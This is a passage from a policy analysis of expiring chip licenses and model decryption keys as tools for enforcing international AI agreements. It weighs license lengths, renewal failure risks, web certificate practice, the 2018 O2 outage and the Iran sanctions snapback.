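A designer can avoid some of these problems by keeping no key in storage. Each time an accelerator starts, it generates a temporary key pair and requests the model key from the issuer. The issuer encrypts the model key with the temporary public key, and the accelerator holds all the keys in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. A saved copy of the issuer's message can't be decrypted after a restart because the temporary private key no longer exists. The accelerator would also need a limit on how long it can run before requesting the key again, or B could leave it on. A timer that counts from the last restart, like Keyfort's, is enough to enforce this limit.

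The drawback is that B depends on the issuer to restart the model. If B's data center lost power while its connection to the issuer was down, the model would stay off until the connection returned, even if the last release had 29 days left. With a stored end date, the model could restart as soon as power returned.

Re-encrypting the weights each period does little by itself to make access expire. Suppose the issuer encrypts the model with one key in January and another in February, then refuses to supply a key for March. If B has saved the January file and any of its devices still has the January key, B can run the January version. If the model hasn't changed, that version is identical to the March version. The issuer can't change files B has already saved, so ending B's access still depends on B's devices erasing their old keys.

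Changing keys has other uses. If the developer improves the model every month, a state that loses access is left with an aging version. Naskar also suggests deriving a separate key for each layer of a model, so that a thief who obtained one key could decrypt only that layer. But if the model stays the same, re-encrypting it adds the burden of distributing large files. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, whereas its key is 32 bytes long.

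| Method | What the device must do | How B might defeat it | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored end date | Keep true time and detect old copies of its memory, even after a power cut | Set the clock back or restore old memory | The model runs until the end date, including after restarts |
| Fresh release at every start | Count time since startup and lose the key when switched off | Slow the timer and avoid restarting | The model stops at the next restart, or when the time limit runs out |
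| New encryption each period | Erase each old key | Keep an old file and a device with the old key | The latest version runs for as long as its key lasts |

All these methods also fail if B extracts the model key or the readable weights while its access is still valid.

### Lapsed model keys and lapsed chip licenses

When a model key lapses, B's accelerators can still do other work, so an accidental lapse does less harm than it would with a chip-wide license. A can also refuse renewal over a dispute about one model without shutting down B's data centers.

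But B can use those accelerators at full speed to run a substitute, and some substitutes are free to download. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Programs such as Ollama run compressed versions of them on consumer hardware without any provider's involvement. Nobody can withdraw a key for these models, because their weights are already readable. The same is true of any restricted model if B has kept a readable copy. B could also train a replacement, which it couldn't do on accelerators that had stopped working for lack of a license.

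Unlike an accelerator license, however, withholding the model key would also stop B from running the encrypted model on accelerators it had smuggled in or built without a licensing mechanism. If an agreement used both controls, B could evade them only with both a readable copy of the model and accelerators that run without a license.

A single failure does more damage with model keys, though. B would have to physically bypass the license check on each accelerator separately, but if it extracts the weights once, it can run the model on every accelerator it has. Petrie and Aarne see the same weakness in a proposal to disable tampered accelerators by making their firmware impossible to decrypt. An attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once, possibly from a dishonest employee of the manufacturer.

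Expiring decryption keys would not work on some new hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from the company Taalas with a single model's weights built permanently into their transistors. The chips produce about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU. A chip like this runs its model without decrypting anything, so an issuer could stop it only through a license on the chip itself.

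### The proposed secure weight module

Ordinary trusted execution environments share a processor with an operating system, drivers and other general-purpose software. Gekker and colleagues, from RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organizations, say these environments were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues described an alternative called a secure weight module, which the experts they consulted ranked eighth in importance among priorities for AI security.

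The module would store a model's weights and do all the model's computation inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. It would have no operating system and would accept only a small, fixed set of commands, mainly for sending the model a request and receiving its answer. The weights would be kept in a section of memory with no path to the outside, and a separate monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations. This simplicity would leave an attacker less to exploit and might let engineers prove mathematically that parts of the device were secure.

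A module like this would be a good place to store an expiring key, though a designer would still have to add a trusted clock or counter. Gekker and colleagues want the device to erase its secrets when it detects a break-in, and a lapsed license could trigger the same mechanism. The designer would have to choose between erasing the weights, which B would then need to reload after a late renewal, and erasing only a key that decrypts them.

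Most of this has not been built. Today's tamper-resistant security modules contain relatively simple chips, whereas a secure weight module would have to enclose what amounts to a full GPU. It would need an accelerator that can only run models and cannot copy them out. Gekker and colleagues hope to keep the loss of performance below 10%. The module would also need a stricter standard for tamper resistance than the current American one, FIPS 140-3, whose drafters did not explicitly have hostile states in mind. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to take several years. They also leave open who would generate, hold and replace the keys. In existing systems the hardware vendor usually does this, and under a treaty that vendor could be a company in one of the rival states.

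Even a perfect module would have to release the model's answers, so B could spend its months of authorized access collecting them and training its own model to imitate the restricted one, a technique called distillation. B would still have the imitation after the module erased the original's key. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving less detailed outputs, adding random noise and watching for suspicious patterns of requests, but they regard the problem as unsolved for many uses of AI.

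## Choosing how long a license lasts

A shorter license makes a refusal to renew take effect sooner, while a longer one gives engineers more time to repair a broken connection, and governments more time to settle a dispute, before anything stops. These aims conflict because the chip halts whenever a new license fails to arrive, whether the cause is a refusal or a broken cable. Model keys involve the same trade-off, but a lapsed key stops only one model, so an agreement could reasonably give keys a shorter life than chip licenses.

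### How long a chip runs after a refusal

Suppose each license lasts T days, the owner stores k unused licenses, and a chip keeps working for a grace period of g days after its last license runs out. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) recommends storing several licenses to avoid needless interruptions.

When A refuses to renew, each chip in B's data centers has between zero and T days left on its current license. It then uses the k stored licenses, which last kT days in total, and finally the grace period of g days. Its remaining running time, meaning how long it keeps working after the refusal, is therefore between kT + g and (k + 1)T + g days. If the chips' licenses expire on evenly spread dates, the average chip has T/2 days left on its current license, so the average remaining running time is (k + ½)T + g days.

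Two hypothetical examples show how much the choice matters. With 30-day licenses, one stored license and a 7-day grace period, B's chips would run for another 37 to 67 days, or 52 on average. With one-day licenses, two stored licenses and a 2-day grace period, they would run for another 4 to 5 days, or 4.5 on average.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that B has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of this speed in practice. Together the chips would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^23 a day. Under the monthly setting, B could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 operations in its 52 days, enough to start a training run after the refusal and take it well past the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Under the daily setting, it could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in its 4.5 days, or about a sixth of the threshold.

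The daily setting looks less safe if B has more chips. Negotiators could instead set the license length by dividing the computation they are willing to let B perform after a refusal by the daily output of its chips. For a limit of 10^25 operations, that gives 29 days with 10,000 chips and 2.9 days with 100,000. Counting operations is less useful if A mainly fears a model that B has already trained, because a model that can break into computer networks might do its damage within the first day or two.

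B might also wait to turn away inspectors until its licenses have the most time left. If all its chips renewed on the same day, B could turn inspectors away the day after and have nearly 67 days left under the monthly setting. Spreading out the expiry dates removes this advantage, because some chips are then always close to the end of a license and the total computation left is the same on any day.

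The number of stored licenses needs a firm limit. If B could store six monthly licenses instead of one, its chips would keep running for at least 187 days. The limit is harder to enforce if licenses expire after a set amount of use instead of calendar time, since B could save them up by leaving chips idle.

### How often renewal would fail by accident

The argument for long licenses is that they need fewer renewals, each of which can fail. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 fails, failures are independent, and the chips have no stored licenses, grace period or second attempt. With daily renewals, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%. With monthly renewals, it is about 1.2%.

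These figures are for a site that renews all its chips in one batch, so a failed renewal stops all of them. If 10,000 chips renewed separately, about ten would fail to renew each time, and the operator could treat those failures as routine maintenance.

If a failed renewal is retried once, and the retry is also independent and fails once in 1,000 times, both attempts fail only once in a million times. The yearly risk with daily renewals then falls to about 0.04%, below the 1.2% for monthly renewals without a retry. Stored licenses and a grace period reduce the risk further. Under the daily setting above, with one attempt a day, a chip would stop only after at least four failed attempts in a row. If each success refilled the store, the yearly chance of this would be less than one in a billion.

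That last number is too optimistic, because real failures are rarely independent. A cable that is broken now will probably still be broken in an hour. If one failure in ten had a cause that outlasted every retry and all the spare time, the yearly risk would be about 3.6% with daily renewals and 0.12% with monthly ones. Even this comparison somewhat overstates the extra risk of daily renewals, since a fire at the issuer's signing center is equally likely however often chips renew. The risk from faults of that kind depends on whether the repair takes longer than the chips can wait.

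The formula for remaining running time also gives the longest interruption a chip can survive. In the worst case, a fault begins just as a license runs out, and the chip has only its k stored licenses of T days each and its grace period of g days. It can therefore survive any interruption shorter than kT + g days, which is also the minimum time it runs after a refusal. Each extra day of guaranteed protection against faults therefore gives B another day of running time after a refusal.

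The license length T matters in a different way. It adds up to T days to B's running time after a refusal but guarantees no extra protection, because the fault may come on the license's last day. Short licenses with a generous grace period therefore make better use of the same margin than long licenses do:

| License length | Licenses in store | Grace period | Shortest fault that can stop a chip | Running time after refusal | Average computation after refusal, 10,000 chips |
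|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 7 days | 37 days | 37 to 67 days | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 0 | 7 days | 7 days | 7 to 37 days | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| 1 day | 5 | 2 days | 7 days | 7 to 8 days | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 1 day | 2 | 2 days | 4 days | 4 to 5 days | 1.6 × 10^24 |

The options in the two middle rows give the same protection against faults, but the one with daily licenses leaves B about a third as much computation. Daily licenses could also give governments a month to argue if the agreement set a grace period of about 30 days.

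Shorter licenses mean more work for the issuer and the owner. Daily licenses require 365 renewals a year, compared with 12 for monthly ones, and the site in the earlier example would need a billion signatures every day. Some of the security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design record each license by writing to a permanent bit of memory, and he calculates that five years of daily licenses would take about 2,000 bits per block.

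Operators of isolated data centers would also have to open a channel to the outside more often. Petrie and Aarne suggest using data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, so that licenses can come in without anything leaking out. This would work for licenses that name a chip and carry a serial number, but not for Petrie's main security blocks, because they have to send out a fresh nonce before each renewal.

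### Why the web is moving to shorter certificates

Websites already depend on signed permissions that expire. When a browser opens a secure page, it checks the site's certificate, a statement that links the site's name to its public key. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements, and browsers warn users when a certificate has expired. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and software makers, sets the rules for certificates. The first version of those rules allowed certificates to last up to 60 months.

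By 2025 the limit on how long a TLS certificate could last was 398 days, and in April of that year the CA/Browser Forum approved a schedule for reducing it to 47 (*Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). Twenty-five certificate authorities voted in favor and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, voting as makers of browsers and other software that relies on certificates, all supported it. The schedule sets the limit at 200 days from March 15, 2026, 100 days from March 15, 2027, and 47 days from March 15, 2029 (*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era*, 2025). Hicks's *47-Day TLS Certificates* reports that the first step took effect on schedule. DigiCert, a certificate authority, limits its own certificates to 199 days to avoid exceeding the maximum by accident.

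A certificate authority can also end a certificate early by revoking it. It publishes a notice that the certificate is no longer valid, and browsers are supposed to look this up. The ballot gives several reasons for not relying on revocation alone:

- The growing number of lookups can overwhelm the servers that answer them, causing delays and failures.
- A page may draw on dozens of sites, each with its own certificate, so lookups slow it down. Some browsers stop waiting for an answer.
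- Revocation requires several parties to act. Authorities must revoke some certificates within 24 hours, but they don't consistently do so.

The ballot calls expiry dates and their enforcement "incredibly reliable" compared with revocation. A browser needs only the certificate and the current date to enforce an expiry date. Revocation, like a stop command sent to a chip, fails if the message doesn't arrive. The argument for expiry is stronger under a treaty, because B would block these messages on purpose, whereas on the web they usually go missing by accident.

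The ballot also points out that a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue and becomes less reliable with age. For example, the website may have a new owner. Similarly, a license that A signs after a clean inspection provides little assurance about B's conduct two months later.

The Forum's decision shows that an industry with long experience of expiring permissions considers renewal every month or so manageable. It doesn't yet show that this works in practice, since the 47-day limit is more than two years away. Under a treaty, B would also have no other issuer, whereas a website that one authority turns down can go to another. Website owners also have little reason to attack the mechanism that makes visitors trust them.

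The web's experience may help most with routine operations. The ballot's backers expect shorter lifetimes to encourage automatic renewal. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* gives a schedule in which operators renew after two-thirds of a certificate's life, so they would replace a 47-day certificate at about day 30 and have 17 days left to fix any problem. Under a treaty, early renewal would have a drawback, because it works much like keeping a license in reserve. If each new 47-day license ran from its day of issue, B would always have between 17 and 47 days left, and 32 on average.

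### The O2 outage of 2018

An expired certificate disabled much of a national phone network in December 2018. *O2 network outage* (2019), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, traces the outage to software that the mobile operator O2 had bought from Ericsson to manage its users' connections. The software failed when a certificate built into the program expired at 4:30 in the morning on December 6. The outage affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers and lasted almost 23 hours.

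O2's emergency team started work within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took about 12 hours. Nobody had told O2 about the hardcoded certificate, and its tests for new software weren't designed to catch that kind of error. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps to protect its network.

Other operators besides O2 were affected. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) reported disturbances on the same day for customers in several countries who used two particular versions of the software. *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (Daffron and Quantrill, 2018) reported that more than 11 countries were affected, including Japan. A calculation that treated each operator's risk as independent would have badly underestimated the chance of so many failing together. Retrying wouldn't have helped, because the program would have found the same expired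 certificate each time.

A grace period of two days would have covered the whole repair if the software had raised an alarm when the grace period began. Without an alarm, the same failure would have come two days later. Varied expiry dates would also have helped, because the operators would have learned of the problem when the first machines failed, before the rest did.

The outage does not support long licenses, because long-lived certificates are easy to forget, particularly when they are embedded in a supplier's software, whereas a fault in a daily renewal would be noticed within a day. But a treaty would create a similar shared weakness if every chip depended on the same issuer's software. Under the daily setting above, an error in that software that took a week to fix would stop all the chips of both A and B.

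### Intervals proposed for AI chips

Researchers have proposed intervals for chips ranging from half a day to three months, none of them based on data about how long repairs or disputes take. Petrie's 2025 paper, which recommends licenses lasting days, assumes two licenses a day for each security block in one calculation and daily licenses in another. The paper suggests monthly licenses for blocks that reveal part of a stored secret with every license, so that the secret lasts longer.

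A chip could have some blocks with daily licenses and others with monthly licenses. After a refusal, the daily blocks would normally stop the chip within days. If B had bypassed those, the monthly blocks would still stop it some weeks later.

The rules a chip enforces could last longer than its license. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the report by Petrie and colleagues, keeps that report's three-month interval for updates but proposes about one month for the first versions, so that engineers can correct early mistakes quickly. The interval could lengthen as the firmware proves stable.

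Certificate lifetimes on the web have shortened from years towards weeks. There is a case for starting cautiously with chip licenses too, because a renewal system is likely to have the most faults when it is new. An agreement could begin with short licenses and a long grace period, then shorten the grace period as the parties learned how often renewals failed and how long repairs took.

License length also affects how soon new rules apply. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each license specify the oldest firmware version it works with, so that an owner has to install recent rules to keep the chip running. With three-month licenses, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months, or longer if they had stored extra licenses that still work with the older version.

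A deadlock over new rules could also stop every chip when the old rules expired. To prevent this, *International Security Applications* proposes requiring all the approving states to sign new rules, but letting a majority, or even a single state, extend the current ones. A and B could adapt this to licenses by letting a neutral third party sign one 14-day extension while they argued over a refusal. The chips would run longer only during a dispute, so the ordinary license could stay short.

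However, a state that could sign an extension alone might publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly keeping the old ones in force in some of its own data centers. Requiring more signatures makes this harder. Another proposed safeguard is to keep each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the state can't secretly approve two conflicting versions. Extensions might be unnecessary if chips' baseline permissions were generous enough for most ordinary work to continue after a lapse.

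### Shortening the interval in a crisis

Petrie and colleagues want an update interval that can be "tightened" or "loosened" as circumstances change. One reason to tighten it is that faster progress in AI would make the rules go out of date sooner. Another is that better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation. Fifty-two days of running time might therefore be acceptable when two states sign an agreement but dangerous three years later, even if neither has added any chips.

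But an issuer can't shorten licenses it has already issued. Suppose A and B used the monthly setting and switched to daily licenses at the start of a crisis. B's chips would still hold between 30 and 60 days' worth of the old licenses, and if A refused to renew during that time, the chips could keep running until those licenses ran out. B could agree to cancel its old licenses by installing new firmware, but it would have little reason to do so if it expected A to refuse renewal.

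Two states that think they might someday need short licenses would therefore do better to adopt them while relations are good. Switching early would also make it less likely that either state sees a sudden move to shorter licenses as a threat.

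## What refusing renewal adds to treaty enforcement

Enforcing a treaty usually takes five steps. Someone detects a possible breach, an agreed body confirms it, the parties choose a response, they impose a penalty, and the penalty begins to harm the violator. Refusing to renew a license can shorten the last three steps. It doesn't help detect breaches, because a state that hasn't noticed any cheating has no reason to refuse.

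### Where a lapse saves time

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out this sequence in detail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI, wrote the draft, which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. A state that suspects another of a breach notifies it, and the suspected state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't resolve the concern, the accusing state can go to a 15-member Executive Council. The Council can approve an inspection by majority vote, and the suspected state must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage and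 military attack.

The early steps have deadlines, but the draft sets none for the Council's vote on a violation or for the states that would have to apply the sanctions. Expiring licenses could shorten this process. In an invented example, detection takes 120 days, the finding 30 and the decision 60, and the penalty takes 30 days to arrange and another 90 to have much effect, for a total of 330 days. If A could refuse renewal on its own on the day of the finding, B's chips would stop about 155 days after the cheating began with the one-day licenses from the earlier example, or 202 days with the 30-day licenses. With one-day licenses, detection would take up more than three-quarters of the 155 days.

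*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., July 2025), a report led by Oxford researchers, uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain the value of detecting and answering cheating quickly. Two players both gain from cooperating, but each does better in any single round by cheating. Cooperation can last if the players expect to meet again and care enough about later rounds. Faster detection and response in effect shorten each round, so cooperating can be worthwhile even for fairly impatient players.

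A simplified calculation leads to the same conclusion. It assumes that A always detects cheating eventually, that B gains v from cheating each day until the penalty takes effect, and that B then loses a total of P. Cheating benefits B overall if it lasts longer than P/v days. If the penalty cancels out 180 days of gains, B would benefit from cheating under the 330-day and 202-day sequences, but not under the 155-day one.

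Renewal requests may provide a clue to cheating, although refusing them can't reveal it. Harack and colleagues suggest that a late request could trigger an inspection, because the owner might be tampering with the chip. They also warn that AI chips often break down, so a missing request proves little by itself. At a site with 100,000 AI chips, an annual failure rate of 5% (again an illustrative figure) would mean about 14 failures a day.

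### Reversing the default

Under a licensing treaty, an activity stops unless the issuers agree to let it continue, whereas under an ordinary treaty it continues until states agree to stop it. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare chip licensing to payroll taxes, which an employer withholds before paying the employee. They compare fines and the seizure of illicit chips to collecting back taxes.

Refusing renewal matters most when states can't agree. If every license needs signatures from both A and B, A can withhold its signature without anyone's consent, whereas a penalty that both had to agree on would require B to consent to its own punishment. Each issuer in a larger group could do the same if the agreement required all of them to sign.

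A treaty can also use different defaults for different decisions, as MIRI's draft does. States must report training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations to a new international agency before the runs start. If the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the run may go ahead, although the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. The agency's director can change the limits on training immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. If the agency judges that it can't determine what some chips are doing with its methods, their owner must switch them off, even if nobody has proved a breach.

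### The Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a reversed default that governments have used. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and UN Security Council Resolution 2231 provided for lifting UN sanctions in return. Under the "snapback" mechanism, a participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" (UN News, 2025). The Council then had to vote on continuing the sanctions relief, and the old sanctions returned automatically unless it adopted a resolution to do so.

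According to Security Council Report (2025), the participants first had up to 35 days to settle the dispute among themselves. If they failed, notifying the Council started a 30-day period. If no member had proposed a resolution after ten days, the Council's president had to propose one, so nobody could stall by proposing nothing. The whole procedure could take 65 days, about as long as the longest running time under the 30-day licenses.

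Russia and China, as permanent members of the UN Security Council, could have vetoed any new sanctions on Iran. Snapback avoided this by having the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, so either Britain or France could restore the sanctions alone by vetoing the continuation.

In late August 2025, Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. On September 19, a proposal to continue sanctions relief failed in the Security Council (UN Press, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). Russia and China then asked for six more months of relief to allow further diplomacy (Iran International, *UN rejects Russian-Chinese push to delay Iran sanctions snapback*, 2025). The Council rejected this on September 26 by nine votes to four, with two abstentions (UN Press, *Security Council Fails to Adopt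 Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*), and the sanctions returned the next day.

The September 26 resolution failed without a veto because it received only four of the nine votes it needed. But the nine states that voted against it could not have imposed the same sanctions anew over a Russian or Chinese veto. The ordinary default applied a year later, on September 17, 2026, when eleven of the Council's fifteen members supported a US proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions. Russia and China vetoed it, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports.

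Reversing the default did not settle whether the three European governments had the right to start the process. At a Council meeting in March 2026, Russia and China argued that snapback had never taken effect. Russia's representative said the European governments had lost the right to use it through their own violations, according to UN Press' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. Iran takes a similar position, and its envoy also argued that the resolution and all its nuclear restrictions had expired on October 18, 2025, according to Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*. Britain, France and the United States maintain that the sanctions are in force and bind every UN member.

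The dispute has weakened the sanctions in practice. The Council committee that is supposed to oversee them was revived only formally. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the committee had no chair and no panel of experts. Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for the panel in April. Filling these posts required agreement, so the ordinary default applied again and they stayed empty. Snapback also did not restore inspections. Britain's ambassador said in September 2026 that Iran had given international inspectors no access to its nuclear sites since June 2025, before the Europeans acted.

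UN sanctions work only if governments apply them, and a government that considers them invalid may keep trading. Chip licenses would partly avoid this problem, because a chip without a valid license stops working even if its owner has a strong legal argument against the refusal. A refusal to renew could therefore take effect while its legality was still in dispute, provided the lock worked.

The argument over procedure would remain, however, and if other states thought A had broken the rules by refusing, they might sell B unlicensed chips or help it unlock its existing chips. In the Iranian case, officials warned before the sanctions returned that Iran might leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in response, according to Security Council Report. The treaty between A and B would need to specify who may refuse, on what grounds, and whether a state that is itself in breach keeps that right.

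The Iranian case also shows how an end date can force a decision. Resolution 2231 was due to end on October 18, 2025, and the Europeans had to use snapback before then or lose it. They notified the Council about seven weeks before that date. If A's right to refuse renewal ended on a fixed date, A might face the same choice and refuse renewal over a dispute it would otherwise have kept negotiating.

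### Refusing after a breach, a missed inspection or a withdrawal

A might refuse renewal to punish a proven breach. Suppose inspectors find records showing that B used a restricted model to break into foreign networks, which A never approved. A chip can't detect what its owner does with a model's answers, so no rule built into the chip could have prevented this. Petrie and colleagues think licenses suit such cases, because an issuer can act against one party on evidence from outside the device. Refusing renewal would also take away B's means of repeating the breach.

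The difficulty is keeping the punishment in proportion to the breach. Withholding the model key would be more precise than stopping all of B's chips. Harack and colleagues also mention a possibility they call very hypothetical, in which a license sets the percentage of full performance at which a chip may run. A could then cut B's chips to 90% for a month, and B could respond with an equal cut. If A could only switch B's chips on or off, it might let small breaches pass, since B would probably respond by stopping A's chips too.

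A could instead make renewal depend on inspection, signing B's next license only if inspectors had visited within, say, the past 90 days. If B turned away the inspection team, as in the opening example, A wouldn't have to prove that B was hiding anything. It would only have to show that the visit didn't take place, which is much easier than showing what thousands of chips were computing. Refusing renewal on this basis would therefore shorten the process of finding a violation as well as the later steps.

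If A may refuse to renew B's licenses because no inspection has occurred, A could abuse this rule by never sending a team. The agreement could prevent this by requiring A to renew whenever B had offered access on agreed terms. B might also have honest reasons to delay an inspection, such as a security alert at the site, so the rule would need to allow a short period for rescheduling, during which B's licenses could run normally.

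Harack and colleagues describe a way to apply the same idea to a newly trained model. Hardware in B's data center encrypts the finished model with keys from both A and B, so that neither can open it alone. B then submits it for checks in a data center that both sides trust. If the model passes, A gives B the missing key without ever seeing the weights. If the results raise questions, A can hold the key back until B answers them. B has a strong reason to cooperate because it has already paid for the training and wants its model. If the agreement collapses before A hands over the key, B would presumably have to train the model again. The key doesn't need to expire, since the model stays locked until A acts, but A can't withdraw the key once B has it.

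The third occasion for refusal is the end of the agreement. If B withdraws lawfully, A has no breach to punish, but A may have granted some permissions on the condition that B stayed. The clearest example is a model that A supplied, whose key could reasonably lapse when the agreement does. B would object more strongly to losing the use of accelerators it had bought or built itself.

MIRI's draft requires a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice. During that time, the state must remove its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. Letting the state's decryption licenses lapse could enforce part of this even if the state stopped cooperating.

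The notice period creates a dilemma for A. If A kept renewing licenses for the full year, the 10,000 chips from the earlier example could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, more than ten times the EU AI Act's threshold. If A stopped as soon as B gave notice, B would do better to prepare in secret and give no notice. A and B could compromise by continuing the licenses during the notice period but requiring more frequent inspections. Harack and colleagues also consider letting the state under inspection run its own licensing system while the other side watches every license it issues. B could then leave with all its chips working, which makes joining easier, but A could no longer make B stay by refusing renewal.

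### Binding commitments renewed early

Petrie and colleagues propose binding commitments in which each state locks its own devices into agreed rules for a fixed term, and the devices can prove to the other state that they are locked. These commitments would give A warning of B's departure without giving A any control over B's chips.

Suppose A and B each make a 180-day commitment and promise to renew it by day 120. If B hasn't renewed on day 121, A knows something is wrong while B's chips still have almost 60 days left under the old rules. A can ask for an explanation, prepare its defenses or let its own commitment run out on the same date. No outside issuer controls renewal, so nobody can use the system to shut down a rival's data centers.

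The parties would want these promises to be conditional, with A bound only if B is bound too. Petrie and colleagues say this is hard to build into a device, and propose that the parties take turns committing small batches of their chips. If each batch contained a tenth of a state's chips, and A waited for B to match each batch before committing the next, A would never have more than a tenth of its chips committed ahead of B's.

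Chips keep working when a binding commitment expires, so a software fault would not interrupt anyone's work, but it could accidentally free B's chips from the treaty. The early renewal date gives engineers time to fix such a fault and gives A time to find out whether it is real. If B has decided to leave, A can act on the warning but can't extend the restriction.

### Sanctions, inspections and sabotage compared

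Under MIRI's draft treaty, states should try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before they turn to sabotage or force, except in emergencies. Refusing renewal could come before any of these, because it is milder than an attack and more direct than a trade ban. The comparison below is based largely on reasoning from the designs and the draft treaty. Only the entry on the speed of sanctions draws on a real case, Iran.

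| Measure | Speed | Reversibility | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing renewal | 4 to 67 days with the license settings described earlier | High: a new license restarts the chips | Only chips and models that depend on the license |
| Sanctions | 30 days for the Iran snapback to take legal effect; economic damage builds up more slowly | Fairly high in law, but lost trade may not return | Much of the economy, with only an indirect effect on existing chips |
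| Inspectors confirming that chips are off | About as long as it takes to reach the site, if the owner cooperates | High: the owner can switch the chips back on | Every chip at the site, with or without a license |
| Sabotage | Possibly immediate, after long preparation | Low if it destroys hardware | Any chips the attacker can find and get at |

Inspectors could do much of this work without any new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access to data centers can often replace technical mechanisms that don't exist yet. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras right away, and under MIRI's draft they could keep checking that idle chips stay off. But all of this requires the owner's cooperation, and an owner who has just turned inspectors away is unlikely to let them in to watch it switch off its chips.

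Petrie and colleagues point out that if an issuer can prove it has issued no license for a chip, others can know without visiting the chip that it isn't running. If state A must sign every license, it already knows which ones it has signed. A third state relying on the agreement would need proof, and Petrie and colleagues note that proving a license was never issued is harder than proving that one was. The proof also can't show whether a chip is running if its owner has removed the lock.

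Sabotage has the widest reach because it doesn't depend on the target's earlier consent. It can destroy unlicensed chips in an undeclared building, which refusing renewal wouldn't affect. But it carries the greatest risk of retaliation, and a mistaken attack can't be undone. If A instead refused renewal over a misunderstanding, it could sign new licenses the next morning. B would lose some working time, and a long training run would resume from its last saved state.

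### What inspectors would need to check

Harack and colleagues argue that how an agreement is enforced changes what the parties have to verify. In an ordinary arrangement, one party (B) runs its computations, gives the other (A) a record that B can't later alter, and submits to checks later, with enforcement after that. A wants these delays to be short so that B can't cheat for long, while B may want them long so that its secrets lose value before A's tools examine them. Licensing can make the check happen earlier, since the issuer can demand evidence before the next period of computing begins.

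Licensing creates new things to verify. Harack and colleagues note that a licensing scheme works only if the other side can be sure the hardware can't run secretly without a license. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that every relevant chip is on the list and that its lock works, and the parties would have to be sure nobody else can sign valid licenses. Most of this work has to happen while relations are good, because it requires access to the chips.

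A would still need inspections, records of B's computations or its own intelligence gathering to detect a forbidden training run. Licensing reduces the need to verify that B has carried out a penalty, since the chips apply it automatically.

Some rules in MIRI's draft would support a license list, although the draft doesn't rely on licensing and mentions on-chip controls as only one of several methods. States would have 120 days to gather all clusters more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites, and would have to update their register of these chips at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction. Without this rule, B could report a few working chips as broken every day, hide them among the real failures, and use them to practice removing the lock.

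Smaller clusters would remain outside the declared sites. If their chips had no locks, refusing renewal wouldn't affect them, and a state might be tempted to collect those chips after leaving the agreement. Harack and colleagues don't claim that enforcement built into hardware would be enough to make an agreement politically credible.

### When a state has its own chips or copies

Refusing renewal works worst against states that make their own accelerators or have kept a readable copy of a restricted model, and this is the main objection to relying on it. These states are also likely to be among the few able to train dangerous models. A refusal would immediately affect a small state that depends on imported chips, but sanctions might also work against such a state.

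The larger the share of B's computing power that runs without a license, the less A gains by refusing renewal. Suppose a training run would take 30 days on all of B's chips. If a tenth of that computing power is unlicensed, the run would take about 300 days after a refusal, which gains A about 270 days. If half is unlicensed, the run would take 60 days, which gains A only 30. If B already has a readable copy of the model, refusal won't delay B's first use of it, but with a tenth of the computing power B could run only about a tenth as many copies at once.

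Defenders of the method can reply that delay and warning may still be worth having. No arrangement can hold a powerful state in an agreement forever, and Harack and colleagues assume that a full exit is always a danger. With licenses, B would have to build up unlicensed capacity before leaving or unlock its existing chips afterward, and either might alert A. States already consider such delays when they negotiate over nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues note that the time a state would need to build a weapon affects how often others insist on checking.

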